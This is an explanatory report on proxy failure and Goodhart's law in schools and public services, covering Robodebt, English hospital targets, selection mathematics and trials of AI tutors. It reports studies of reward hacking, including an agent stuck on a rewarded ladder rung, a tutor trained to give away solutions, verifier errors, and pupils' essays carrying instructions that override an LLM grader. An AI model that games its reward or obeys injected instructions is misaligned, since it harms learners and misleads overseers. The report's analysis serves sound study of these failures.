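# How AI systems optimise the wrong measure in education and public services

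## Proxy measures and how AI systems come to optimise them

A proxy measure is a quantity that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. For example, schools count correct answers because teachers cannot observe learning, and welfare agencies compare records because they cannot observe need or honesty. Developers build AI systems for schools and welfare agencies to raise or predict these numbers, and sometimes a number improves without serving its purpose.

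In a field experiment at a Turkish high school, pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model got far more practice problems right than classmates without one. They then did worse than those classmates on the exam that followed, which they took without the chatbot. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2015 to 2019 used a fixed rule, without machine learning, that averaged each welfare recipient's yearly income across fortnights. It raised far more debts than staff had ever raised by hand. The government later refunded hundreds of thousands of them because averaged income was not enough to establish that a person owed anything.

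### From a purpose to an objective

In this report, the intended outcome is what a school or agency wants to achieve, such as lasting learning or help for those most in need. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for that outcome. The objective is the quantity that developers build or train a system to raise or to predict well. Developers train a predictive model to reproduce a label, which is the recorded outcome of each past case. Proxy failure means success on the proxy without matching success on the intended outcome, whatever the cause.

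Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies proxy failure, says in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that whatever function developers give an AI system to optimise is "by definition" only a proxy for what people want from it.

Suppose a school buys tutoring software to help its pupils learn. Someone first has to define learning, and chooses being able to add fractions by the end of term. That already leaves out whether pupils can tell when a problem calls for fractions, and whether they want to keep working with them. Someone then writes a test with a fixed number of questions and a set date, which leaves out more. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that people have to construct any proxy with limited time and resources, so it can include only a sample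 of what matters and nothing that happens later. The test therefore can't measure what pupils remember the following year, which is arguably the point of teaching them.

The software then turns answers into data. If one pupil works out the right answer, another guesses it and a third copies it from a hint, the software logs the same entry, "correct", for all three. A pupil who was ill that week has no entry. A developer training a model to predict who will answer correctly would use these entries as labels.

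Last, the developer writes the objective. A common choice for a predictive model is the sum of squared gaps, Σ(y − ŷ)², where y is the label in each case and ŷ is the model's prediction. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible. The formula includes the label but has no term for learning. Because it sums over all pupils, the total can fall when predictions improve for most pupils but get worse for a few. If the developer also has the software choose exercises to raise the share of correct answers, easy exercises and generous hints will raise it.

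A school can take all of these steps carefully, and without them it could not tell whether the software worked at all.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to control inflation by targeting monetary aggregates, which are totals of the cash and deposits in an economy. Each bank tended to choose the aggregate that had seemed most steadily related to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted.

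Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. He does not seem to have meant much by the remark. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without a byline, describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation.

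Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had made a similar point earlier, with more attention to the people involved. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. Campbell's law states that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's remark covers the indicator becoming less informative, and Campbell adds that the work being measured also gets worse.

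Campbell's clearest illustration came from a school programme in Texarkana. Contractors brought in teaching machines and individualised lessons for children who were behind, and their fee depended on how much each child's test score rose. They taught the children the answers to particular items on the final test. When this came out, they pointed out that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators where teachers aim at general competence in the normal way. But he argued that once test scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching as well.

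The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She drew on Keith Hoskin, who had written nearly the same thing the year before and attached Goodhart's name to it. Strathern also applied the idea to examinations, where the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

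Strathern's sentence is the most quotable of the three but the least careful, because it implies that a measure fails as soon as it becomes a target. Goodhart described only a tendency, and Campbell a mounting pressure. Braganza told the University of Bonn that this pressure need not make a measure useless. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, describe attempts to state mathematically when optimising a proxy serves the real goal and when it harms that goal. Other researchers have grouped the ways a proxy can stop tracking the goal into four types.

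### Poor proxies, spoiled proxies and plain mistakes

In casual use "Goodhart's law" gets attached to almost any number that misleads. It helps to be stricter, because the repairs differ.

Some proxies are poor from the start. If an agency uses past spending on a person as the label for their need, its model will misjudge people who needed care but never got it, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. Robodebt's averaged income was another such proxy, because it was wrong for anyone who worked irregularly during the year.

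Other proxies, such as the Texarkana test scores, start out sound and deteriorate because somebody optimises them. This is the Goodhart effect in the narrow sense, where optimising a proxy weakens its link to the intended outcome. Even a careful check against old data before launch gives little protection, because the data come from a time when nobody was optimising the proxy.

Sometimes the figure itself is wrong because a clerk mistyped a date of birth or a programmer reversed a sign, and correcting the entry or the code fixes it. Such mistakes can do serious damage, but they are a different subject from poor proxies and Goodhart effects, which a search for bugs will not find because the system is working as its developers built it.

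### Waiting times in the English health service

Public servants produced proxy failure on a large scale before algorithms were involved. From 2001, the Department of Health in England published an annual star rating for each health service organisation, or "trust", which combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the reported results with the independent evidence they could find up to 2004.

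The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were attending. By March 2003 virtually nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. The National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, also found evidence that shorter stays in emergency departments had made patients more satisfied.

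In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a patient survey only 77 per cent said that this had been their experience. What hospitals did to meet the target partly explains the gap. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was taking its measurements. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have kept those ambulances from other emergencies. A separate target required a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, and hospitals met it by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found signs that somebody had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.

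The worst documented harm was in an eye clinic. A major hospital met its target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

Poor proxies, Goodhart effects and plain mistakes were all present at once, and Bevan and Hood give enough detail to tell some of them apart. Star ratings bore no relationship to the clinical quality of adult critical care, so they were a poor proxy for it. The ambulance queues were a Goodhart effect. Time since arrival in the department had been a fair guide to how long a patient waited, until hospitals began to control when patients entered. Plain mistakes were common too. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence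 of deliberate misreporting at only three.

Bevan and Hood say nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the targets worked and says waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". He is probably right about waiting times, because the gap between England and its neighbours is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone. It is still unclear whether patients were better off overall, because the waiting-time figures did not include the eye clinic's losses.

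### What automation changes

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) acknowledges that optimising metrics is neither new nor unique to AI, but argues that most current AI approaches fundamentally do little else, and do it unusually efficiently. Comparison with the health service gives some idea of how AI differs, though this rests more on reasoning than on experiment.

When an agency runs every case through one model, a badly chosen label affects all of them, and no neighbouring office does things differently and so exposes the fault. The star ratings, by contrast, covered about 600 organisations that did not all respond alike. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of providers gamed their figures.

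An AI system can learn to exploit a flawed measure quickly, which leaves less time for anyone to notice. Star ratings came out once a year, and managers needed time to find loopholes, so inspectors had some chance of catching up. Training a model consists of many small adjustments, each in whatever direction improves the objective, and developers can complete all of them before the system is used with any pupil or claimant.

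The largest change when AI systems take over work from people is probably that they pursue the objective literally. Bevan and Hood classify public servants by motive, and at one end they put "saints", who voluntarily report their own failures to the authorities. One example is St George's, a hospital trust that twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work before the government withdrew its status. Most people are not saints, but a nurse with a four-hour target knows what the target is for and can disregard it when her patient needs something else. An optimising program has only the objective. If easier exercises raise the share of correct answers, training will favour easier exercises, and whether anybody has learned fractions will affect training only if a developer has found a way to measure that too. A chatbot can be given its purpose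 in words, but its developers still train it on scores.

Automation closes some loopholes. If a clock automatically logs each ambulance's arrival, nobody can record eight and a half minutes as less than eight. But the people a model scores can still adapt to it. Nearly fifty years after formulating his law, Goodhart examined what happens when they do in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper imagines a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest historical data and then publishes the formula, which multiplies each item of information about a person by a weight and adds up the results. Later applicants want a high score and can alter their information at a cost.

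In the simplest case, changing an item by an amount a takes the applicant ca²/2 in effort, where c measures how hard the item is to fake. If the item has weight β in the formula, the change adds βa to the score. The applicant does best by choosing a = β/c, which inflates the score by β²/c. Doubling an item's weight therefore quadruples the inflation. The historical data were clean and the code has no bugs, so the inflation is purely a Goodhart effect.

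In this simple case every applicant inflates by the same amount, so a statistician who knows the costs can subtract a constant and recover the original predictions. But the applicants keep faking, because although it costs each of them β²/2c, anyone who stopped alone would lose twice that in score.

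## How optimisation weakens the link between a measure and its goal

A score can become a worse guide to its goal even when everyone follows the rules. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A school can run into regressional and extremal effects just by selecting high scorers. A causal effect requires someone to intervene to raise the measure, and an adversarial effect requires a second party whose goals differ from those of the people relying on the measure. The mechanisms often occur together.

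### The four mechanisms in schools and services

Regressional effects come from noise. An inexact score reflects both the goal and random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Kane and Staiger (2002) estimated that for an American school with 68 pupils in a grade, the confidence interval for its average reading or maths score (roughly, the range of values that chance leaves plausible) ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools that size. Luck averages out even less in smaller schools, so they are overrepresented at both the top and bottom of a ranking. According to Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013), many charities, including the Gates Foundation, funded small schools without also checking the bottom of the ranking.

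Extremal effects appear when somebody pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, compared maths scores in 2022 with the time pupils spent on digital devices for leisure before or after school. Pupils who spent two to four hours a day scored higher than those who spent less, but pupils who spent more than four hours scored lower than the two-to-four-hour group. An analyst with data only on pupils below four hours would conclude that more screen time goes with better maths. A programme that then maximised screen time would carry pupils past the point where the pattern turns. (The figures are correlations, so screen time may not have caused any of the difference.)

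A causal effect occurs when the person raising a measure breaks the connection that made it informative. Suppose scores on two tests go together partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, the pupils no longer differ in this skill, and one score predicts the other less well. This can happen even if the teacher understands the tests perfectly. As Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the pupils need not be worse off, though further training of the same kind may achieve less and less. Altering the marks is a cruder way of breaking the connection.

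Adversarial effects come from people whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. For example, a pupil whose essay will be marked by software can write instructions to that software into the essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes an experiment in which forceful instructions of this sort could override the grading guidance of a language model that had only a simple, unprotected prompt. A human reader would probably have caught them. The ambulances queuing outside English hospitals were an adversarial case that involved no software, since the managers wanted to meet the target and the government wanted faster care.

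### What selecting on a noisy score costs

The regressional effect is the only one of the four that nobody can avoid, because no practical measure is exact. The loss it causes can be calculated.

Suppose a school can offer extra tuition to 5 per cent of its pupils and wants to choose those who would gain most. Its proxy is an estimate, U = V + E, where V is a pupil's gain relative to the average and E is the error. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Since they contribute equally to the spread of U, a pupil with estimate U has an expected V of U/2.

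The top 5 per cent of a normal distribution lies on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy U has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The selected pupils therefore average about 2.92 on U, and their average gain, V, is half of that, 1.46. If the school could select on V directly, the average gain would be 2.06.

A head teacher who took the estimates at face value would get half the gain she expected. Selecting by the noisy estimate would still achieve about 71 per cent of the best possible result, while drawing lots would produce an average gain of 0. A stricter cut-off would raise the average gain further.

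Selection weakens the link between proxy and goal. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 across all pupils but only about 0.35 within the selected group, because the selected pupils' estimates lie close together while their true gains still vary widely. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation fades towards zero as selection tightens but the goal keeps rising. A fading correlation therefore isn't enough reason to drop a proxy, and it matters more whether the goal is still rising.

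The calculation depends on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors are rarely enormous. Heavy-tailed errors are enormous far more often, so the highest scores belong mostly to cases with enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when such errors are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal has, the average goal among the selected cases falls back to the average for everybody as the cut-off rises. Mild selection may still help, but extreme selection does no better than choosing at random.

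*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough limit on how small a share can be selected using a proxy with heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, which would be very good for most school measures, selecting less than about the top half is risky. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

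It is hard to know in advance whether a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A test with a fixed maximum avoids the most extreme errors, since a mark out of 40 cannot be wrong by more than 40. Minutes of use have no such limit in practice, because a pupil can leave an app open all night. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's replies during training, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors were too. Their reassuring results also require the errors to be independent of the goal, and they acknowledge that real errors seem not to be.

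### A proxy that rises while the goal falls

Independence fails when the error tends to be large where the goal is low. Let c be the covariance of V and E, which is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For normally distributed quantities, the expected goal is then

U × (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c).

With c = 0 and both variances equal to 1, this gives U/2, as before. The multiplier is negative when c is below −Var(V). For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. The top 5 per cent by proxy score then average 2.92 on the proxy but −0.73 on the goal, which is worse than random selection would give. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same multiplier for strict selection, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes a negative multiplier impossible.

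A tutoring program's own choices could set the proxy against the goal in this way. In an invented example, a pupil has 60 minutes for mathematics. Unaided, she gets through 10 problems, answers 60 per cent correctly and learns 1 unit from each problem she attempts. With hints, she gets through 30 problems and answers 95 per cent correctly, but learns only 0.1 units from each.

| How the pupil spends the hour | Problems | Correct answers | Units of learning |
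|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| With hints | 30 | 28.5 | 3 |

Software that maximises correct answers chooses hinted work, which adds 22.5 correct answers but reduces the pupil's learning by 7 units. Every minute moved from unaided to hinted work adds 0.375 correct answers and removes about 0.12 units of learning, so even a small amount of optimisation reduces learning. This differs from the tuition example, where more optimisation still brought gains, though smaller ones than expected.

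If every pupil worked unaided, those who answered more problems correctly might well be learning more, and the school would have good reason to trust the count. Hints weaken this link because they cause the count to rise without increasing learning. This result depends on the invented figures, since hints would increase both the count and learning if each hinted problem taught more than a third of a unit.

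*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines errors in the automatic checks that developers use to train language models, such as running a program against a set of tests. Let p be the share of answers that pass the check and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. Correct answers that pass then make up p(1 − q) of the total. If p rises from 60 to 80 per cent while q rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the reward rises by a third, but the share of these correct answers falls from 54 to 48 per cent. This share falls whenever the loss from a higher q outweighs the gain from a higher p.

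Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect this from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, answer and check result. The record would look statistically the same if all the passing answers were correct, so more data from the same check doesn't help. A school that has only a log of correct answers is in much the same position, because 28.5 correct answers could equally come from an excellent hour of learning.

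### Rewarding a step on the way to the goal

Learning takes weeks to show up, while a program can count practice sessions every day. Pupils who never practise will not learn much, so developers have good reason to reward practice as a step towards learning.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a model with three states to show how badly optimising the wrong measure can turn out. In the common state, the reward is 0, and each attempt to reach an intermediate state succeeds with a small probability ε. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1. From there, the system can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state and usually waits a long time for its next chance.

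With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per period. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the step leads to the goal, gives it a credit of M/20, or 5, instead of the true −1. By the designer's measure, a system that keeps moving on now earns an average of about 1.03 per period, while one that stays at the step earns 5. The optimal system under this measure therefore stays at the step permanently. Its true reward is −1 in every period, the worst possible result in the model. Under the paper's condition, any credit above εM/(1 + ε) has this effect. Here that threshold is just under 1, or about 1 per cent of the reward for the goal.

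The paper's main theorem generalises this within the same three-state model. Suppose the designer's measure mixes each state's true reward with the future reward that people expect it to lead to. If expected future reward makes up any fixed share of the mix, however small, the optimal system ends up with the worst result once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A learning app plausibly fits the pattern. Each practice session is a step that takes the pupil's time and is worthwhile only because it leads to mastery. A pupil can master fractions only once and may take a long time to master something else, but she can open the app every evening. If the developer rewards each session for its own sake, the system scores higher when a pupil keeps practising without mastering fractions than when she learns them and leaves. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which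 an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder has patients repeatedly resist their compulsions for a minute at a time without ever building up to a cure.

Developers can add the credit unintentionally, because they often have a model infer what people want from their choices. If a teacher prefers long practice sessions because she expects them to bring benefits in the summer, the model may infer that she values long sessions in themselves. The paper proves that one common method makes this mistake when people's choices reflect the rewards they anticipate.

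Some evidence comes from working systems, but only from games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs a ladder to get a key, an agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example. According to the paper, trouble is also likely elsewhere when the goal is valuable but rarely reachable and some easily repeated step looks valuable because of what it leads to. Developers reward steps because this can speed up training considerably. In a real school, somebody would presumably notice a pupil who spent all year on fractions. The developer could then fix that reward, though the system might settle on another step instead.

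### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that not every error in a reward is dangerous. The paper analyses policy gradient training, the main method for training language models on scores. Roughly, this method makes an output more likely if its score is above the model's current average, and this effect is stronger for outputs that the model already produces often.

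Two kinds of scoring error are usually harmless under this method. If a poor output's score is wrong but still below the average, the model generally won't learn to produce that output. If the model almost never produces an output, a wrong score for it has almost no effect on training.

An error in scoring can even help a model learn the best output. If the model often produces a mediocre output and only rarely the best one, training with accurate scores first makes the mediocre output more common, and progress can then stall for an arbitrarily long time. In simulations with a reward of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, the model concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated. When the researchers gave the mediocre output an incorrect score of −1, the model moved directly to the best one.

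In a test closer to ordinary marking, they then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to meet two requirements in each reply. They gave it either half a mark for each requirement or a full mark only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, half marks could leave it learning only that one, while all-or-nothing marking could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some cases, however, half marks taught both requirements quickly and all-or-nothing marking failed.

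A developer may want a tutoring chatbot to give accurate replies that leave the last step to the pupil. If the developer gives half marks for accuracy alone, which seems fair, a chatbot that already answers accurately might keep earning those half marks and never learn to leave out the last step. Whether this happens will depend on the model the developer starts from.

The theory is much simplified, since it covers a single prompt and a simple kind of model. Shang and colleagues still class it as harmful to score a bad output above the best one, and the tutoring program's count of correct answers does this when it ranks the hour with hints above the unaided one.

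### When a proxy remains safe to optimise

Nearly every proxy leaves something out, so incompleteness alone is a poor test of safety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the danger arises when a proxy omits or wrongly values information and an optimiser can exploit the flaw. A proxy is "hackable" if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is also not enough to tell whether the behaviour that optimisation actually produces will be good or bad.

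The results suggest some conditions to look for, though no theorem lists every safe one. The easiest case is one-off selection, as with the extra tuition. It helps on average if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the goal. Label bias breaks the second condition because the error then depends on who the person is.

A system that acts to raise its proxy has to meet the stricter condition that the easiest way to raise the proxy also serves the goal. In the invented tutoring case, a developer could check this before training by listing what the software can do and asking whether each action would raise the count without teaching. Hints would fail this check. If the developer counted only unaided answers, the hinted hour would score 0 and the unaided hour 6, so the software would choose correctly between them, though it might still find easier problems. For the same reason, a reward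 for an intermediate step is safer if the system cannot collect it repeatedly without reaching the goal. Where people know how a system scores them, it should also be hard for them to change the score without changing what it is meant to measure.

Optimising less also helps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tests of a rule that stops training early, before the proxy and the true reward can diverge. The rule prevented Goodhart effects in every test, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the simulated environment. The loss seemed smaller where the proxy was close to the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends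 to cause catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount yields valuable results. The right amount is difficult to find without some way of observing the goal.

Perhaps the most useful condition is that somebody keeps measuring the goal separately during optimisation. Moya and colleagues adjusted training using auditors' verdicts on whether some of the passing answers were actually correct. In their language-model experiment, reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the decline. A school could do something similar by having a sample of pupils take a test without the software's help. The test would also be a proxy, but the software would not have been trained on it.

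## Tutoring systems that optimise correct answers

A correct answer during practice shows what a pupil can do at that moment, with whatever help is available. A teacher usually wants to know what the pupil will be able to do later, alone. Psychologists call the first performance and the second learning, and one can rise while the other falls. A pupil who has just read a worked example can copy its steps through ten similar problems and forget the method within a week. If she spreads the same practice over several days, she makes more mistakes because she partly forgets the method between sessions, but she tends to remember it for longer.

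Researchers measure learning with an unassisted test, which pupils take without AI help, and ideally also with a delayed test, taken days or weeks after practising. The choice of test can change how good a tutor looks. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the mathematics platform Eedi describe a randomised trial (one that assigns people to conditions by chance) with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi gave them either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human expert or Google's LearnLM model with an expert checking each of its messages. The pupil then tried the same question again and later went on to a new topic.

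| Help after the mistake | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% correct | 56.2% correct |
| Human tutor | 91.2% correct | 60.7% correct |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% correct | 66.2% correct |

Human tutors beat hints by about 26 percentage points on the repeated question, but by 4.5 points on the next topic. Some drop is expected, since performance on a new topic depends on much besides the last conversation, but anyone who judged the tutors by corrected mistakes would have greatly overestimated how much pupils learned.

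LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the new topic, a promising but uncertain result with a plausible range from −1.4 to +12.4. The experts rewrote or edited about a quarter of its messages, most often because its questioning had outlasted the pupil's patience, so the trial tested a model and an expert together. Pupils met the next topic as they moved through the course, with no set delay.

### How software estimates mastery

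Long before chatbots existed, tutoring software had to estimate whether pupils had learned a skill. A widely used method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. For each skill, the program stores a probability p that the pupil has learned it, and updates p after every answer. The update uses three numbers, which developers usually estimate from earlier pupils' records: the chance g of guessing correctly without the skill, the chance s of slipping despite having it, and the chance t of learning it from one problem.

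After a correct answer, the revised probability is

p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g].

After a wrong answer, it is

p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

In either case, the program then adds the chance that the pupil learned the skill while working on the problem, which gives p′ + (1 − p′)t.

Suppose p is 0.4, g is 0.2, s is 0.1 and t is 0.2, and the pupil answers correctly. A pupil with the skill would do so with probability 0.9, and a pupil without it with probability 0.2. So p′ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises the estimate to 0.80. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.26. A second correct answer raises it from 0.80 to 0.96, above the 0.95 that many programs require before they move a pupil on.

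The calculation is sound as long as g is right. If the pupil has a chatbot open and can get the correct answer nine times in ten whether or not she has the skill, the true g is 0.9. The formula then gives a p′ of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54), or 0.40, the same as before she answered, so her correct answer is no evidence that she has the skill. A program that still sets g to 0.2 will mark the skill as mastered after two correct answers. The standard model also leaves out forgetting, so p stays at 0.96 over the summer holidays.

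Many programs use a simpler rule and move a pupil on after three correct answers in a row, which she can achieve through persistence alone. A pupil who learns nothing and has a steady 60 per cent chance of getting each problem right will reach three in a row after about nine problems on average. If hints raise her chance to 95 per cent, she will need between three and four on average.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County Schools, an American district. The pupils practised mathematics on a platform called NUMI. The researchers randomly decided whether each pupil had an AI tutor or only the platform's ordinary support, whether the mastery rule applied, and which of two topics the pupil practised. All pupils took a test a week later.

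The mastery rule led more pupils to get three correct answers in a row, as expected when progress depends on it, but the rule alone did not improve their results a week later. Pupils who had the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. The most encouraging delayed results came from pupils who had both the tutor and the rule, though the gain was only marginally significant and came mainly from the material in the first exercise.

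The trial has one of the strongest designs in the field. According to its analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the delayed test covered both topics, so the researchers could compare each pupil's score on the topic she had practised with her score on the one she had not. This removes most of the effect of differences in general ability. However, the practice was brief, and the test had only one question for each type of exercise. The null result is evidence against brief practice under the three-in-a-row rule, but weaker evidence against a year of mastery learning with regular review.

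### Chatbots that supply the answer

Pupils with a general-purpose chatbot can ask it for solutions, which is an easier way to raise their practice scores than getting three lucky answers. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of doing this in the Turkish experiment mentioned at the start of the report. They gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils one of two tutors built on GPT-4, or no tutor. GPT Base resembled the ordinary ChatGPT interface. GPT Tutor had instructions meant to protect learning, and gave hints designed by teachers instead of full solutions.

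During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base than without a chatbot, and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. On the unassisted exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss, but its users scored no higher on the exam than pupils who had never had a chatbot.

On average, GPT Base users scored 48% higher than pupils without a chatbot in practice, but 17% lower on the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have preferred GPT Base to no chatbot, although it did harm. Practice scores did not indicate the size of the harm either, since the tutor with the larger practice gain was the safer one.

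The pupils optimised these scores themselves, by using GPT-4 as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch". Nobody had trained the model to raise them. The effect is causal in the sense described earlier, because when pupils used the chatbot this way, a right answer no longer meant that they had worked it out.

Developers can build the same fault into the tutor itself. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutors built on large language models, describes a tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained by trial and error on simulated pupils. The tutor gave away more solutions when they put more weight on whether the pupil solved the problem at once. Putting more weight on good teaching reduced the number of problems solved in the short term.

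A university trial found a milder version of the Turkish result. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, offered a system called GPTutor to students on an American discrete mathematics course, where much of the work is writing proofs. Its chatbot answered questions, under instructions to guide students without giving solutions. Its proof reviewer commented on a student's work and highlighted faulty passages, but only after the student had written a draft. The researchers randomly gave 77 students access after the first midterm exam and made 78 others wait until after the second.

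While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher, after adjustment for earlier homework. Once the other group got access, the difference disappeared. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the group with early access scored 2.3 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. The figures imply a plausible range for the exam effect of about −5.4 to +0.7 points, so a substantial benefit is unlikely.

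An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025), covers the same students but uses a different name for the system, so the two count as one study. It reports unadjusted homework averages of 99.6 per cent with the system and 96.6 per cent without. With nearly everybody close to full marks, homework could hardly have shown who understood proofs. Students in the waiting group could also use other AI tools outside exams, so the trial compared GPTutor with whatever they would have used anyway.

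Among students with the same confidence and earlier exam score, every 100 extra messages to GPTutor's chatbot were associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm. Use of GPTutor's other part, the proof reviewer, showed no such association. This comparison is much weaker than the randomised one, because students chose how much to use each part, and those already struggling probably used the chatbot more. Still, the chatbot's guardrails were imperfect. Auditors found that it followed its instructions in all 80 conversations they sampled, but the earlier version of the paper acknowledges that a student who kept demanding the answer could get it.

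### Choosing the next problem

Some systems decide what a pupil should practise next without changing the explanations. Researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices bring the most reward over time. The idea goes back to the early 1960s. In 21 of 36 experiments up to 2019 that compared such a program with simpler ways of ordering material, the program beat every alternative on at least one outcome, usually a later test or the time pupils took to reach mastery.

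The programs succeeded mostly where psychologists already had a good theory. In vocabulary learning and similar tasks, where each item stands alone, they beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments. The best programs modelled forgetting, so they repeated a word when the learner was about to forget it. Two experiments with programs that didn't model forgetting found no advantage. No experiment showed a program beating every alternative when topics built on one another, as they do in most of the school curriculum.

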